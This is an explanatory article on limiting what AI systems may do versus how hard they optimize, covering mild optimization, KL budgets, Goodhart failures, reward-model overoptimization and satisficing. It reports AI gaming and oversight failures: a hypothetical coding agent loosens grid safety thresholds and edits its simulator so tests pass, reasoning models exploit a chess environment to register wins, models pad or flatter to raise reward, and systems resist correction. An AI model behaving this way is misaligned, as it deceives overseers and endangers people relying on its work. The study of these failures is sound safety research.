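# Limiting what AI systems may do or how hard they optimize

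## What is the difference between limiting what an AI may do and limiting how hard it optimizes?

Most AI systems work by selecting for a high score on some measure. Training adjusts a model until its outputs score well, and many systems also compare candidate moves or answers while they run and keep the one that scores best. The measure is nearly always a *proxy objective*, a substitute for what people actually want. No program can directly measure whether an answer helped someone, so developers use something they can compute, such as a rating from a second model that imitates human judges. A system that scores well on the proxy can do harm where the proxy differs from what people want, and much AI safety research looks for ways to contain that harm without first perfecting the proxy.

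A *scope limit* restricts what an AI system does. It narrows the system's *task breadth*, meaning the range of tasks or domains in which it has competence or permission to work, or its *action scope*, meaning the tools, permissions, duration and reach through which it can affect the world. An *intensity limit* restricts *optimization intensity*, which is how strongly the system, or the process that trains it, selects for high scores. It may be a decision rule inside the system, a gentler training method or a ceiling on computing power.

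### One pink car

In *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a user who asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. The system scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It can still raise its expected score after the first coat, because it can never be quite certain that its cameras work, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success outranks one with a 0.999 chance. A second coat raises the odds a little, and so does a spare car. A system that maximizes its expected score therefore has no stopping point, and in the extreme case it turns all the matter within reach into pink cars.

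Suppose the developer now limits the system's scope to one garage, one car, one tin of paint and no network connection. The system can no longer fill the galaxy with cars, but it still chooses the highest-scoring plan available inside the garage, so it uses the whole tin. If someone has left a phone on the workbench, a plan that uses it to get more paint will score slightly higher than one that doesn't.

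Now suppose there is no garage, and the system may instead carry out any plan that has at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. It then has no reason to push the probability higher. But extravagant plans also meet the threshold, so the rule allows them. Arbital points out that a system that optimizes mildly might still find a low-effort plan that ends with galaxies full of pink cars. The 0.95 rule removes the pressure towards extreme options without ruling any of them out, whereas the garage removes options however hard the system searches.

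A goal can seem to limit both what an AI may do and how hard it optimizes, but limit only the first. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, a limited time and a limited amount of effort. Its example is the enchanted broomstick in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", ordered to fill one cauldron before 1 pm. The order fixes the place and the deadline, but the broomstick still floods the workshop because each extra bucket makes it very slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.

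### Four combinations, and a third dimension

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is narrow and intense. Its training and its search at each move both select only for the probability of winning. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes it as superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence, is also narrow and intense. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it does this more accurately than the most capable scientists. It was optimized mostly in training, which fitted the network closely to known structures.

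A pocket calculator is narrow, and it is mild because it follows a fixed procedure without searching among alternatives. It still multiplies better than any person, which shows that skill is different from intensity of optimization. The best-known grid for classifying AI systems, the "Levels of AGI" of Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), classifies systems by breadth and performance. It places calculator software at the bottom as "non-AI" and AlphaFold at the top as superhuman, even though a calculator's multiplication is also superhuman.

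The initial models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) are examples of broad and mild systems. They were GPT-3 language models that had learned to imitate human-written demonstrations but had not yet trained against any reward. Such a model responds to a wide range of instructions by sampling one plausible answer, without trying to find the best one. It is mild only with respect to human approval, though, because its original training selected very hard for accurate text prediction. A claim that a system is mild therefore means little unless it names the objective.

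OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is broad because it works across many fields, and intense because its training rewarded successful reasoning and it uses extra computation on a problem before answering. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites o1 as an example of a trend towards generalist systems, and today's leading models have gone much further in the same direction.

Autonomy, which is how far a system acts without human approval, varies separately from both what the system may do and how hard it optimizes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems from 0 to 5 on several scales. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 3 and 3, and AlphaGo 3 and 1. The car is therefore more autonomous than Claude but less general. Requiring human approval also doesn't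 weaken a system's search. If a person had to approve every move AlphaGo proposed, AlphaGo would still search just as hard for the move most likely to win.

People easily confuse limits on what an AI may do with limits on how hard it optimizes. A commenter on Arbital's task entry reports first taking "task AI" to mean an AI without autonomy, though autonomy was optional in the intended system. Two formal frameworks treat autonomy as a separate dimension, but neither measures how hard a system optimizes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy (causal impact on an environment), goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort measures of agents under five headings, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. A regulator using either framework could give identical profiles to a model that answers once and to the same model picking the best of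 60,000 attempts.

### How to measure intensity

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization in bits. His method ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome that occurred, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. Choosing the best of 1,024 equally weighted options gives log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target gives about 20.

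The calculation requires a preference ordering and a baseline probability for each outcome without any optimization. For most real problems nobody can supply these exactly, as Yudkowsky concedes. One reader objected that the result doesn't account for how many trials the optimizer needed. Another usefully distinguished power, which an observer can see in the outcome, from effort, which depends on the search method and the resources each step uses.

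For language models, researchers mostly use KL divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution has moved from a *base distribution*. Here the base distribution is the model's distribution of answers before optimization. The KL divergence is the average, over answers from the optimized model, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

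The divergence has an exact formula for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model drafts *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues give it as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits, for *n* = 1,024. Always picking the top answer from a fixed list of 1,024 equally likely answers would give 10 bits. Best-of-*n* gives less because the model writes new drafts each time, which makes the distribution of winners more spread out. The winner of one batch may rank in the top five-thousandth of everything the model could have written, and the winner of the next only in the top three-hundredth.

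KL divergence has become the usual measure for limiting how hard training optimizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call it "optimization effort" and describe the generally accepted method, which is to raise the proxy score as far as possible while keeping the divergence from a reference model within a limit *K*. In their mathematical model, where the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the true gain can never exceed σ√(2*K*), so quadrupling *K* only doubles this bound. They found that reward optimization in practice behaves much like choosing from a series of random draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to Yudkowsky's description.

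KL is unreliable for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself step by step towards higher reward, produces far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas KL for best-of-*n* grows with the logarithm of *n*. They also explain why no conversion rate would fix this. A change unrelated to the reward, such as writing everything in capital letters, increases KL without selecting for anything, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add almost no KL. A limit of six nats therefore allows different amounts of optimization under the two methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare them. Within a single method, KL works well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes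 that engineers monitor it during training partly because a very large value can indicate a bug.

FLOP, the number of floating-point operations a computer performs, measures the computation that goes into optimization. FLOP/s is a rate, the speed of the hardware. Drafting 1,024 answers takes about 1,024 times the computation of drafting one. Going to 2,048 doubles the computation and adds one bit of selection, or about 0.7 nats of KL. A better search method might find an answer as good as the best of those 1,024 in fifty drafts, which is the same number of bits for about a twentieth of the FLOP. More computation can also widen what a model can do, as when it is trained on more text, rather than make it optimize harder. And a ceiling on training FLOP, the quantity that legal thresholds usually count, does not limit search at run time.

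A decision rule and a *compute cap*, a ceiling on the computing power for training or running a system, are both intensity limits, but they need separate judgement because they can fail for different reasons. Another part of the system can optimize around the rule, and somebody can discover a more efficient method that makes the cap ineffective.

### How to measure breadth

Breadth has no agreed unit. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, but this leaves open what counts as one task. Translation, for example, could be a single task or a separate task for each pair of languages.

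Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality in six verbal levels, from no ability in any domain to the full suite of human cognitive tasks. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) marks a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five broad domains, taken from a psychological theory of human abilities, and combines the marks into a score between 0 and 1. A superhuman Go program and a program that plays every board game ever invented would both score low on that scale, which suggests it is too coarse for setting a limit. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes treating generality as performance and reliability across many tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that if generality is defined by broad performance, nobody can finish assessing it, because the set of tasks keeps growing. It favors measuring how fast a system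 adapts to new tasks.

A narrow permitted task can require broad knowledge, which complicates the matter further. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of machine translation. A good translator needs to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, but it only turns one string of text into another. Action scope is easier to specify, since a developer can at least list the tools and permissions. That list matters a great deal because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress, the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and the environment it works in.

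### Where a limit can sit

Either kind of limit can enter at almost any stage of a system's life.

| Place | Scope limit | Intensity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out the material for unwanted skills | Train on ordinary human behaviour, with no selection for top scores |
| Training reward | Reward one task and charge for off-task effects | Penalize KL divergence, or stop training early |
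| Search at run time | Shrink the list of actions the system may consider | Draw fewer candidates, or accept the first that passes a threshold |
| Tools and permissions | Withhold network access, payments or machinery | Ration computing time or attempts per job |
| Law | Ban or license particular uses | Set a ceiling on computing power |

The two kinds of limit overlap. Quantilization limits how hard a system optimizes by having it choose at random among the top-scoring options from a trusted base distribution, but its effect also depends on which options that distribution contains. A one-hour time limit restricts both how long a system can act on the world and how much searching it can do.

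### Drexler's bounded services

The most developed proposal that relies on both limits is Drexler's, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes a large collection of AI services instead of a single general agent. Each service performs a task of bounded scope and duration. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that a service does something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Some services, such as self-driving cars, are agents, while others, such as translators, are not. A system with an open-ended goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever the goal is. Drexler argues that doing either would be a waste for a system that has one sentence to translate.

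The phrase groups task, time and resources together, which obscures the choice between limiting what a system may do and limiting how hard it optimizes. A service that designs one molecule using a month of a data centre's time has a bounded task but searches very intensely. An assistant with authority over a whole company and two seconds of computation per decision has a broad task but searches little. Either could be called a limited system, but their dangers are quite different.

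Drexler fairly clearly prefers strong optimization within bounds on what a system may do. Optimization removes abilities that a task doesn't need, because they use resources. An efficient translation system will therefore never plan a vehicle's route, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Drexler's resource limit is a poor example of a limit on how hard a system optimizes, because it is mainly a penalty in the objective, which the development process minimizes as hard as it does everything else.

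Arbital takes nearly the opposite view of the same situation. A system that tries as hard as possible to drive its side effects to zero will tend to break any measure of side effects that has even a subtle flaw. Which view is right depends on whether the developer's objective correctly penalizes every off-task effect. If it does, more optimization makes the service safer, as Drexler expects, but if it leaves an effect out, more optimization pushes the system towards that effect.

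## When does more optimization make outcomes worse?

Whether more optimization helps or harms depends on the kind of error in the proxy objective. Suppose a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges, rates every answer exactly two points too high. It still ranks the answers correctly, so the top-scoring answer is the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an error of this kind to show that optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make outcomes worse.

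Random error in a proxy wastes some of the effort spent optimizing it. Gao and colleagues give a formula for a proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed. The share of any rise in score that reflects better quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, a ten-point rise in score brings a five-point rise in quality. The share is never negative, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline in quality.

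More optimization does harm when errors in the measure being optimized grow as the system moves away from familiar cases. For example, people may usually prefer the longer of two answers because longer answers tend to contain more information in ordinary writing. A reward model trained on their choices then learns to reward length. Using it to pick the better of two answers improves quality, but using it to pick the best of ten thousand may just select the most padded one. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

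A *Goodhart failure* is the point at which further optimization of a proxy makes the true result worse. The name comes from Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The case for limiting how hard AI systems optimize depends on the claims that capable systems will reach this point and that developers can't improve the proxy enough to prevent it.

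### How much a safe objective must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most general argument for both claims in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score results regardless of how the system achieved them. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy in advance. The system then learns how its environment works and carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy score. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the designer's real preferences the proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable.

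They define "acceptable" by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by a randomly initialized network knows nothing about its surroundings or anyone's wishes, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images is far more dangerous, because it would rearrange the world into whatever pattern scored highest. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. Their first theorem gives the minimum information the proxy needs to stay above it:

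I ≥ (1/p_att) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| I | Information about the designer's true preferences that the proxy contains, in bits | To be found |
| p_att | Chance that a capable system can produce a particular outcome if it tries, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome with the highest such chance | One in a million |
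| V† | Lowest acceptable average value, where true values run from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| V̄ | Average true value when a capable system optimizes the best goal that anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the designer's preferences | 0.01, together with σ̄/2 |
| σ̄ | Standard deviation of the true value in that case | (as above) |

Bern(*x*) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability *x*, and the KL term measures how much the two coins differ. With the example values, the KL term is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. Dividing that by one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

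Marklund and colleagues explain the multiplication with a toy case in which all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment will make only one group attainable. The designer has to write the objective without knowing which group that will be, so the objective must separate good outcomes from bad ones in every group, which takes about 2.3 bits per group.

The 2.3 million bits amount to under 300 kilobytes, about the text of a short novel. But a human choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, whereas Gao and colleagues used 100,000. However, the bound covers all the information the proxy contains about human preferences, including whatever a reward model learned from human text before it was trained on any comparisons.

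In the paper's example, a utility company has a coding agent maintain its power grid software and rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew of them, but the list of possible tricks is too long to write in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would need millions or billions of them.

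That estimate seems too high, because the KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their records. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, selecting a safe one takes fewer than seven bits, even if its full log occupies terabytes.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human preferences clearly don't work this way, since a blackout that is bad on Tuesday would also be bad on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem for outcomes grouped into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same except that p_att now refers to reaching any outcome in a cell.

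The argument that this probability is still tiny assumes that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a capable system could nearly always reach some future in a broad cell, such as one containing every future in which the grid stays up and nobody gets hurt. For that cell, p_att would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to a few bits. The strength of the bound therefore depends on whether human preferences divide the future into a few broad classes or a vast number of narrow ones, which nobody has measured.

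The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes carries no information about which outcomes are good. This is doubtful in environments that people have built. For example, engineers design power grids so that most of the states an operator can easily reach are tolerable. The theorem further assumes that the proxy stays fixed, but a designer can watch the system and correct the proxy. Marklund and colleagues propose continual learning of preferences as the main alternative to limiting what a system can achieve.

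The result is best read as an explanation of how a small gap in a very capable system's objective could lead to disaster. It doesn't give a usable estimate of how likely that is for any real system.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". In their model, the system maximizes λ times its expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence of its behaviour from the best uninformed behaviour. The parameter λ sets the optimization pressure, and at λ = 0 the proxy has no effect. The theorem states that for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount, and a λ above zero, with which the system does better than it could without any information.

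The proof models the proxy as a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise, and shows that true value initially rises as λ increases from zero, so a small first step of optimization helps. It doesn't establish the best setting of λ, the size of the gain, or whether a real proxy with systematic errors, such as a bias toward length, would behave as well.

The first theorem's bound is much lower for narrow systems, although Marklund and colleagues don't draw this consequence. A machine that can only send each parcel down one of four chutes, and can affect nothing else, has only four possible outcomes. If it can almost always reach the chute it chooses, p_att is close to 1, and with the same threshold and baseline as before, the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Even if every chute jammed half the time, the bound would rise only to about 4.7 bits, which a designer can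 supply in a sentence.

A scope limit can therefore remove this particular argument for danger without weakening the search. But a low bound doesn't prove the system is safe, because the formula gives only the minimum information needed. The calculation also fails if the machine can affect anything outside the chutes, as the car-painting system could through the forgotten phone.

### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

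*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when more optimization will start to make outcomes worse. It draws on mathematical results about the discrepancy between a proxy and the true goal. The method keeps only the candidate models with the highest proxy scores and examines how well they achieve the true goal as the cutoff gets stricter.

Whether more optimization makes outcomes worse depends mostly on whether the true goal or the discrepancy between proxy and goal has the heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are more common. If the true goal has the heavier tail, optimization stays useful ("benign" Goodhart). As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero and further optimization stops helping ("weak" Goodhart). In the "strong" case, the correlation turns negative and further optimization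 does harm, in the worst case without limit. To tell which case applies, a developer would need to know the distribution of the discrepancy, which requires a formula for the true goal that nobody has.

Maier and colleagues conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a principled limit on optimization. They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't optimize beyond a certain level, but give no figure for either.

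The obvious objection is that a safety margin must be measured from some point, and Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find that point, so it is unclear where the limit should go. Their premise is also less certain than their conclusion requires, because the mathematical results cover specific families of distributions, and extending them to general-purpose AI is a judgement.

A developer could reply that advance knowledge isn't necessary, because people can check samples of the system's work as optimization proceeds and stop when quality starts to fall. This works if the decline is gradual and reversible. Maier and colleagues worry about systems that learn to resist correction, where the first clear sign of failure might come too late to correct them. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what kind of failure to expect, and researchers have so far run experiments only on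 the gradual kind.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Asking human judges to rate answers at every stage of optimization is expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies, by best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

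The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two curves fitted the change in the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-*n*, the curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. A developer who allowed four times the KL of the peak would therefore lose the entire gain. For reinforcement learning, the entire gain is lost at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

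Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. So researchers could forecast the decline in this setting, which is an exception to the claim of Maier and colleagues, but only because they had gold scores to fit the curve to.

In these experiments, larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked after more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model. The one with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

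Compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL, best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The experiments therefore give little reason to call either method inherently safer.

The experiment has two limitations that matter for today's systems. It used a gold model in place of human judges, so it leaves out any gap between what judges choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues also assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. Some models can now do something close to this. Maier and colleagues cite tests in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win when they couldn't win legally.

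### What later work confirmed and corrected

Direct alignment methods can have the same problem, even though they train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell with more optimization. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a simple quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well as their curve, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

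The same experiments tested a correction for answer length as a fix. It changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes padding, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways for a model to raise its proxy score. If that is right, a model prevented from using one of them can still use the others.

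Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, went further and called the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that select answers at run time, including best-of-*n*. But as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, their analysis allows four patterns, depending on the conditions: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. In the last case, a developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the later improvement.

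Khalaf and colleagues also offer HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the best strength of selection. "Soft" best-of-*n* weakens selection by favoring high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that always taking the top answer is better if the proxy is accurate, but that some intermediate strength gives the best balance if the proxy has errors.

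In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) proved that the best possible gain in reward equals λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL divergence from the old model to the new one plus the KL divergence from the new to the old. Here λ is the strength of the penalty on KL, so unlike the dial in Goldilocks' Law, a larger value means less optimization. Earlier work had used a rule of thumb that the best possible gain is proportional to the square root of KL. The exact formula reduces to this rule when rewards are normally distributed, which helps explain why the rule had seemed to work.

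The formula also shows why strong optimization magnifies small errors. The best model under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales. If the proxy overrates an answer by one point, the error multiplies that answer's weight by about 2.7 when λ is 1 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

Averaging several reward models reduces the damage, and the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. If every reward model scores long answers too highly, averaging won't correct the error.

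Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compared real methods with the theoretical maximum reward for a given KL, on summarizing Reddit posts and on giving safe answers to harmful prompts. Best-of-*n* came close to the maximum at every level of KL, while two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. Best-of-*n* is therefore an efficient way to raise a measured reward, but that doesn't make it safer, because it also exploits the proxy's errors more for the same amount of KL.

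### KL penalties, early stopping and heavy tails

Developers mostly limit optimization during training in two ways. A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to how far the model has moved from its starting point. Early stopping ends training before the proxy score reaches its maximum. Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect in their experiments. The penalty raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given KL, but not the gold score, which was their measure of true quality. Its only effect on the gold score was to make training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

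Both methods assume that a model close to its starting point is still in the region where the proxy is roughly right. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this can be false when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, which they define to mean that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

For example, suppose the chance that the error in an answer's proxy score exceeds *t* is 1/*t*². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A model that learns to give such an answer once in 100,000 times raises its average proxy score by at least 10, even if true quality does not improve at all. Yet its KL divergence from the original model is less than 0.0002 nats, because it otherwise behaves as before, so a KL penalty barely discourages the change. If the errors followed a normal distribution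 with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about five million nats.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. A KL penalty can therefore be nearly worthless or almost unnecessary, depending on how heavy-tailed the errors are, which developers rarely know.

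To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores of ordinary generated text were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings that would earn extreme scores, but the best they found scored only modestly, and the language model would almost never write them. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would require over 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

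Kwa and colleagues propose a bounded reward, which caps the score each answer can earn so that very rare answers can't dominate the average. Capping only the average score doesn't work, because a model can reach the cap through a few absurd answers and leave everything else unchanged. A hard ceiling on KL divergence may not work either. Kwa and colleagues think it likely that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model would use all the divergence it is allowed to produce ever more extreme errors instead of improving quality. They prove that a similar failure occurs in a system that accepts any option above a very high threshold, which is a problem for some forms of satisficing.

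A recent experiment suggests that, in practice, outcomes can get worse even when KL divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal phrasing.

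The early figures come from a small sample, and the loss may have nothing to do with heavy tails. The KL figure may also understate the total divergence, because training software often reports KL as an average per token (a word or part of one). If this figure is such an average, the divergence over a whole answer would be perhaps a hundred or more times larger. Still, a developer watching that figure would have had no obvious reason to stop.

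### Setting the limit by the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues give the most specific answer to where the limit should be. They argue that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(*pM*), where *M* is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget misses possible improvement, and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

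The budget grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so doubling them adds about 0.7 nats. Taking *p* as 1 for simplicity, 600 comparisons give 6.4 nats and 300,000 give 12.6. Five hundred times the data roughly doubles the budget. The achievable gain grows with the square root of the budget, so it rises by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached for each amount of data. The predicted square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were accurate. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

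This rule describes how the limit should grow, but a developer would still need to measure its starting level, and nobody knows *p* for a real task. The theorem gives an upper bound on the gain, so it shows where further optimization stops helping but not where it starts to do harm. It also assumes that the true quality of different answers is independent and normally distributed, which excludes the heavy tails that worry Kwa and colleagues. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training a model, and they used no human judges.

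If the limit depends on data, developers can move it during training by collecting new comparisons on the model's latest answers and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the gain. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the improvement. This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Retraining also can't recover gains lost to random noise, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

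## Can a system be built to stop at good enough?

A KL penalty or early stopping limits how far training moves a model, but it doesn't determine when the finished system stops looking for a better plan. A decision rule can set that stopping point, and the oldest candidate is *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that passes a set threshold instead of searching for the best. The economist Herbert Simon used the term in the 1950s to describe how people and animals choose. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment once one is good enough.

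As the car-painting example showed, a system with a capped score keeps acting to make success more certain, and a threshold on the expected score still allows extreme plans, such as building a maximizer.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and which accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine. A maximizer with the same utility function always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so handing it the job never lowers the expected total. If the satisficer has a complicated plan that reaches nine, it can also reach nine by rewriting itself as a maximizer and letting the new version do the planning. This may well be easier for a system that can edit its own code.

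This argument usually shows only that the rule permits the change, but one of Armstrong's readers supplied a case in which the rule requires it. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, but it can refuse them and get ten. A satisficer will accept the nine because they meet its target, so before the toss its expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would refuse the nine, so its expected total is (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

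The example depends on the satisficer making one choice at a time. If it could commit in advance to refusing the nine, it would reach its target without rewriting anything. Armstrong accepts this, but concludes that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. That is true in the game show, where only the best strategy reaches nine, but with a target of 8.5 either strategy would be enough.

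Attempts to repair the rule tend to bring back one of the original problems. A system with a threshold on expected utility would accept absurd gambles. If the threshold is nine paperclips, it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹, because the expected total is ten. Capping each outcome at nine before averaging excludes this gamble but makes the system a maximizer with a capped score, like the car-painting system. Another repair would require that the expected total never fall below nine in the future. Armstrong replied that such a system could reach nine and then blind itself or turn itself off, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

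Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if a system that follows it would approve of continuing to follow it. It is reflectively stable if the system would also reject other rules, both for itself and for anything it builds. A satisficer can approve a maximizing successor as easily as a satisficing one. It could also start maximizing without dramatically rewriting itself, because planning involves many small steps where taking the highest-ranking option is as easy to program as taking a random good one.

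Arbital makes an exception for systems that run every step on a fixed algorithm known to satisfice and that build nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. A program that drafts answers with a language model until one passes a check comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, as long as the answers can't set up another optimizer.

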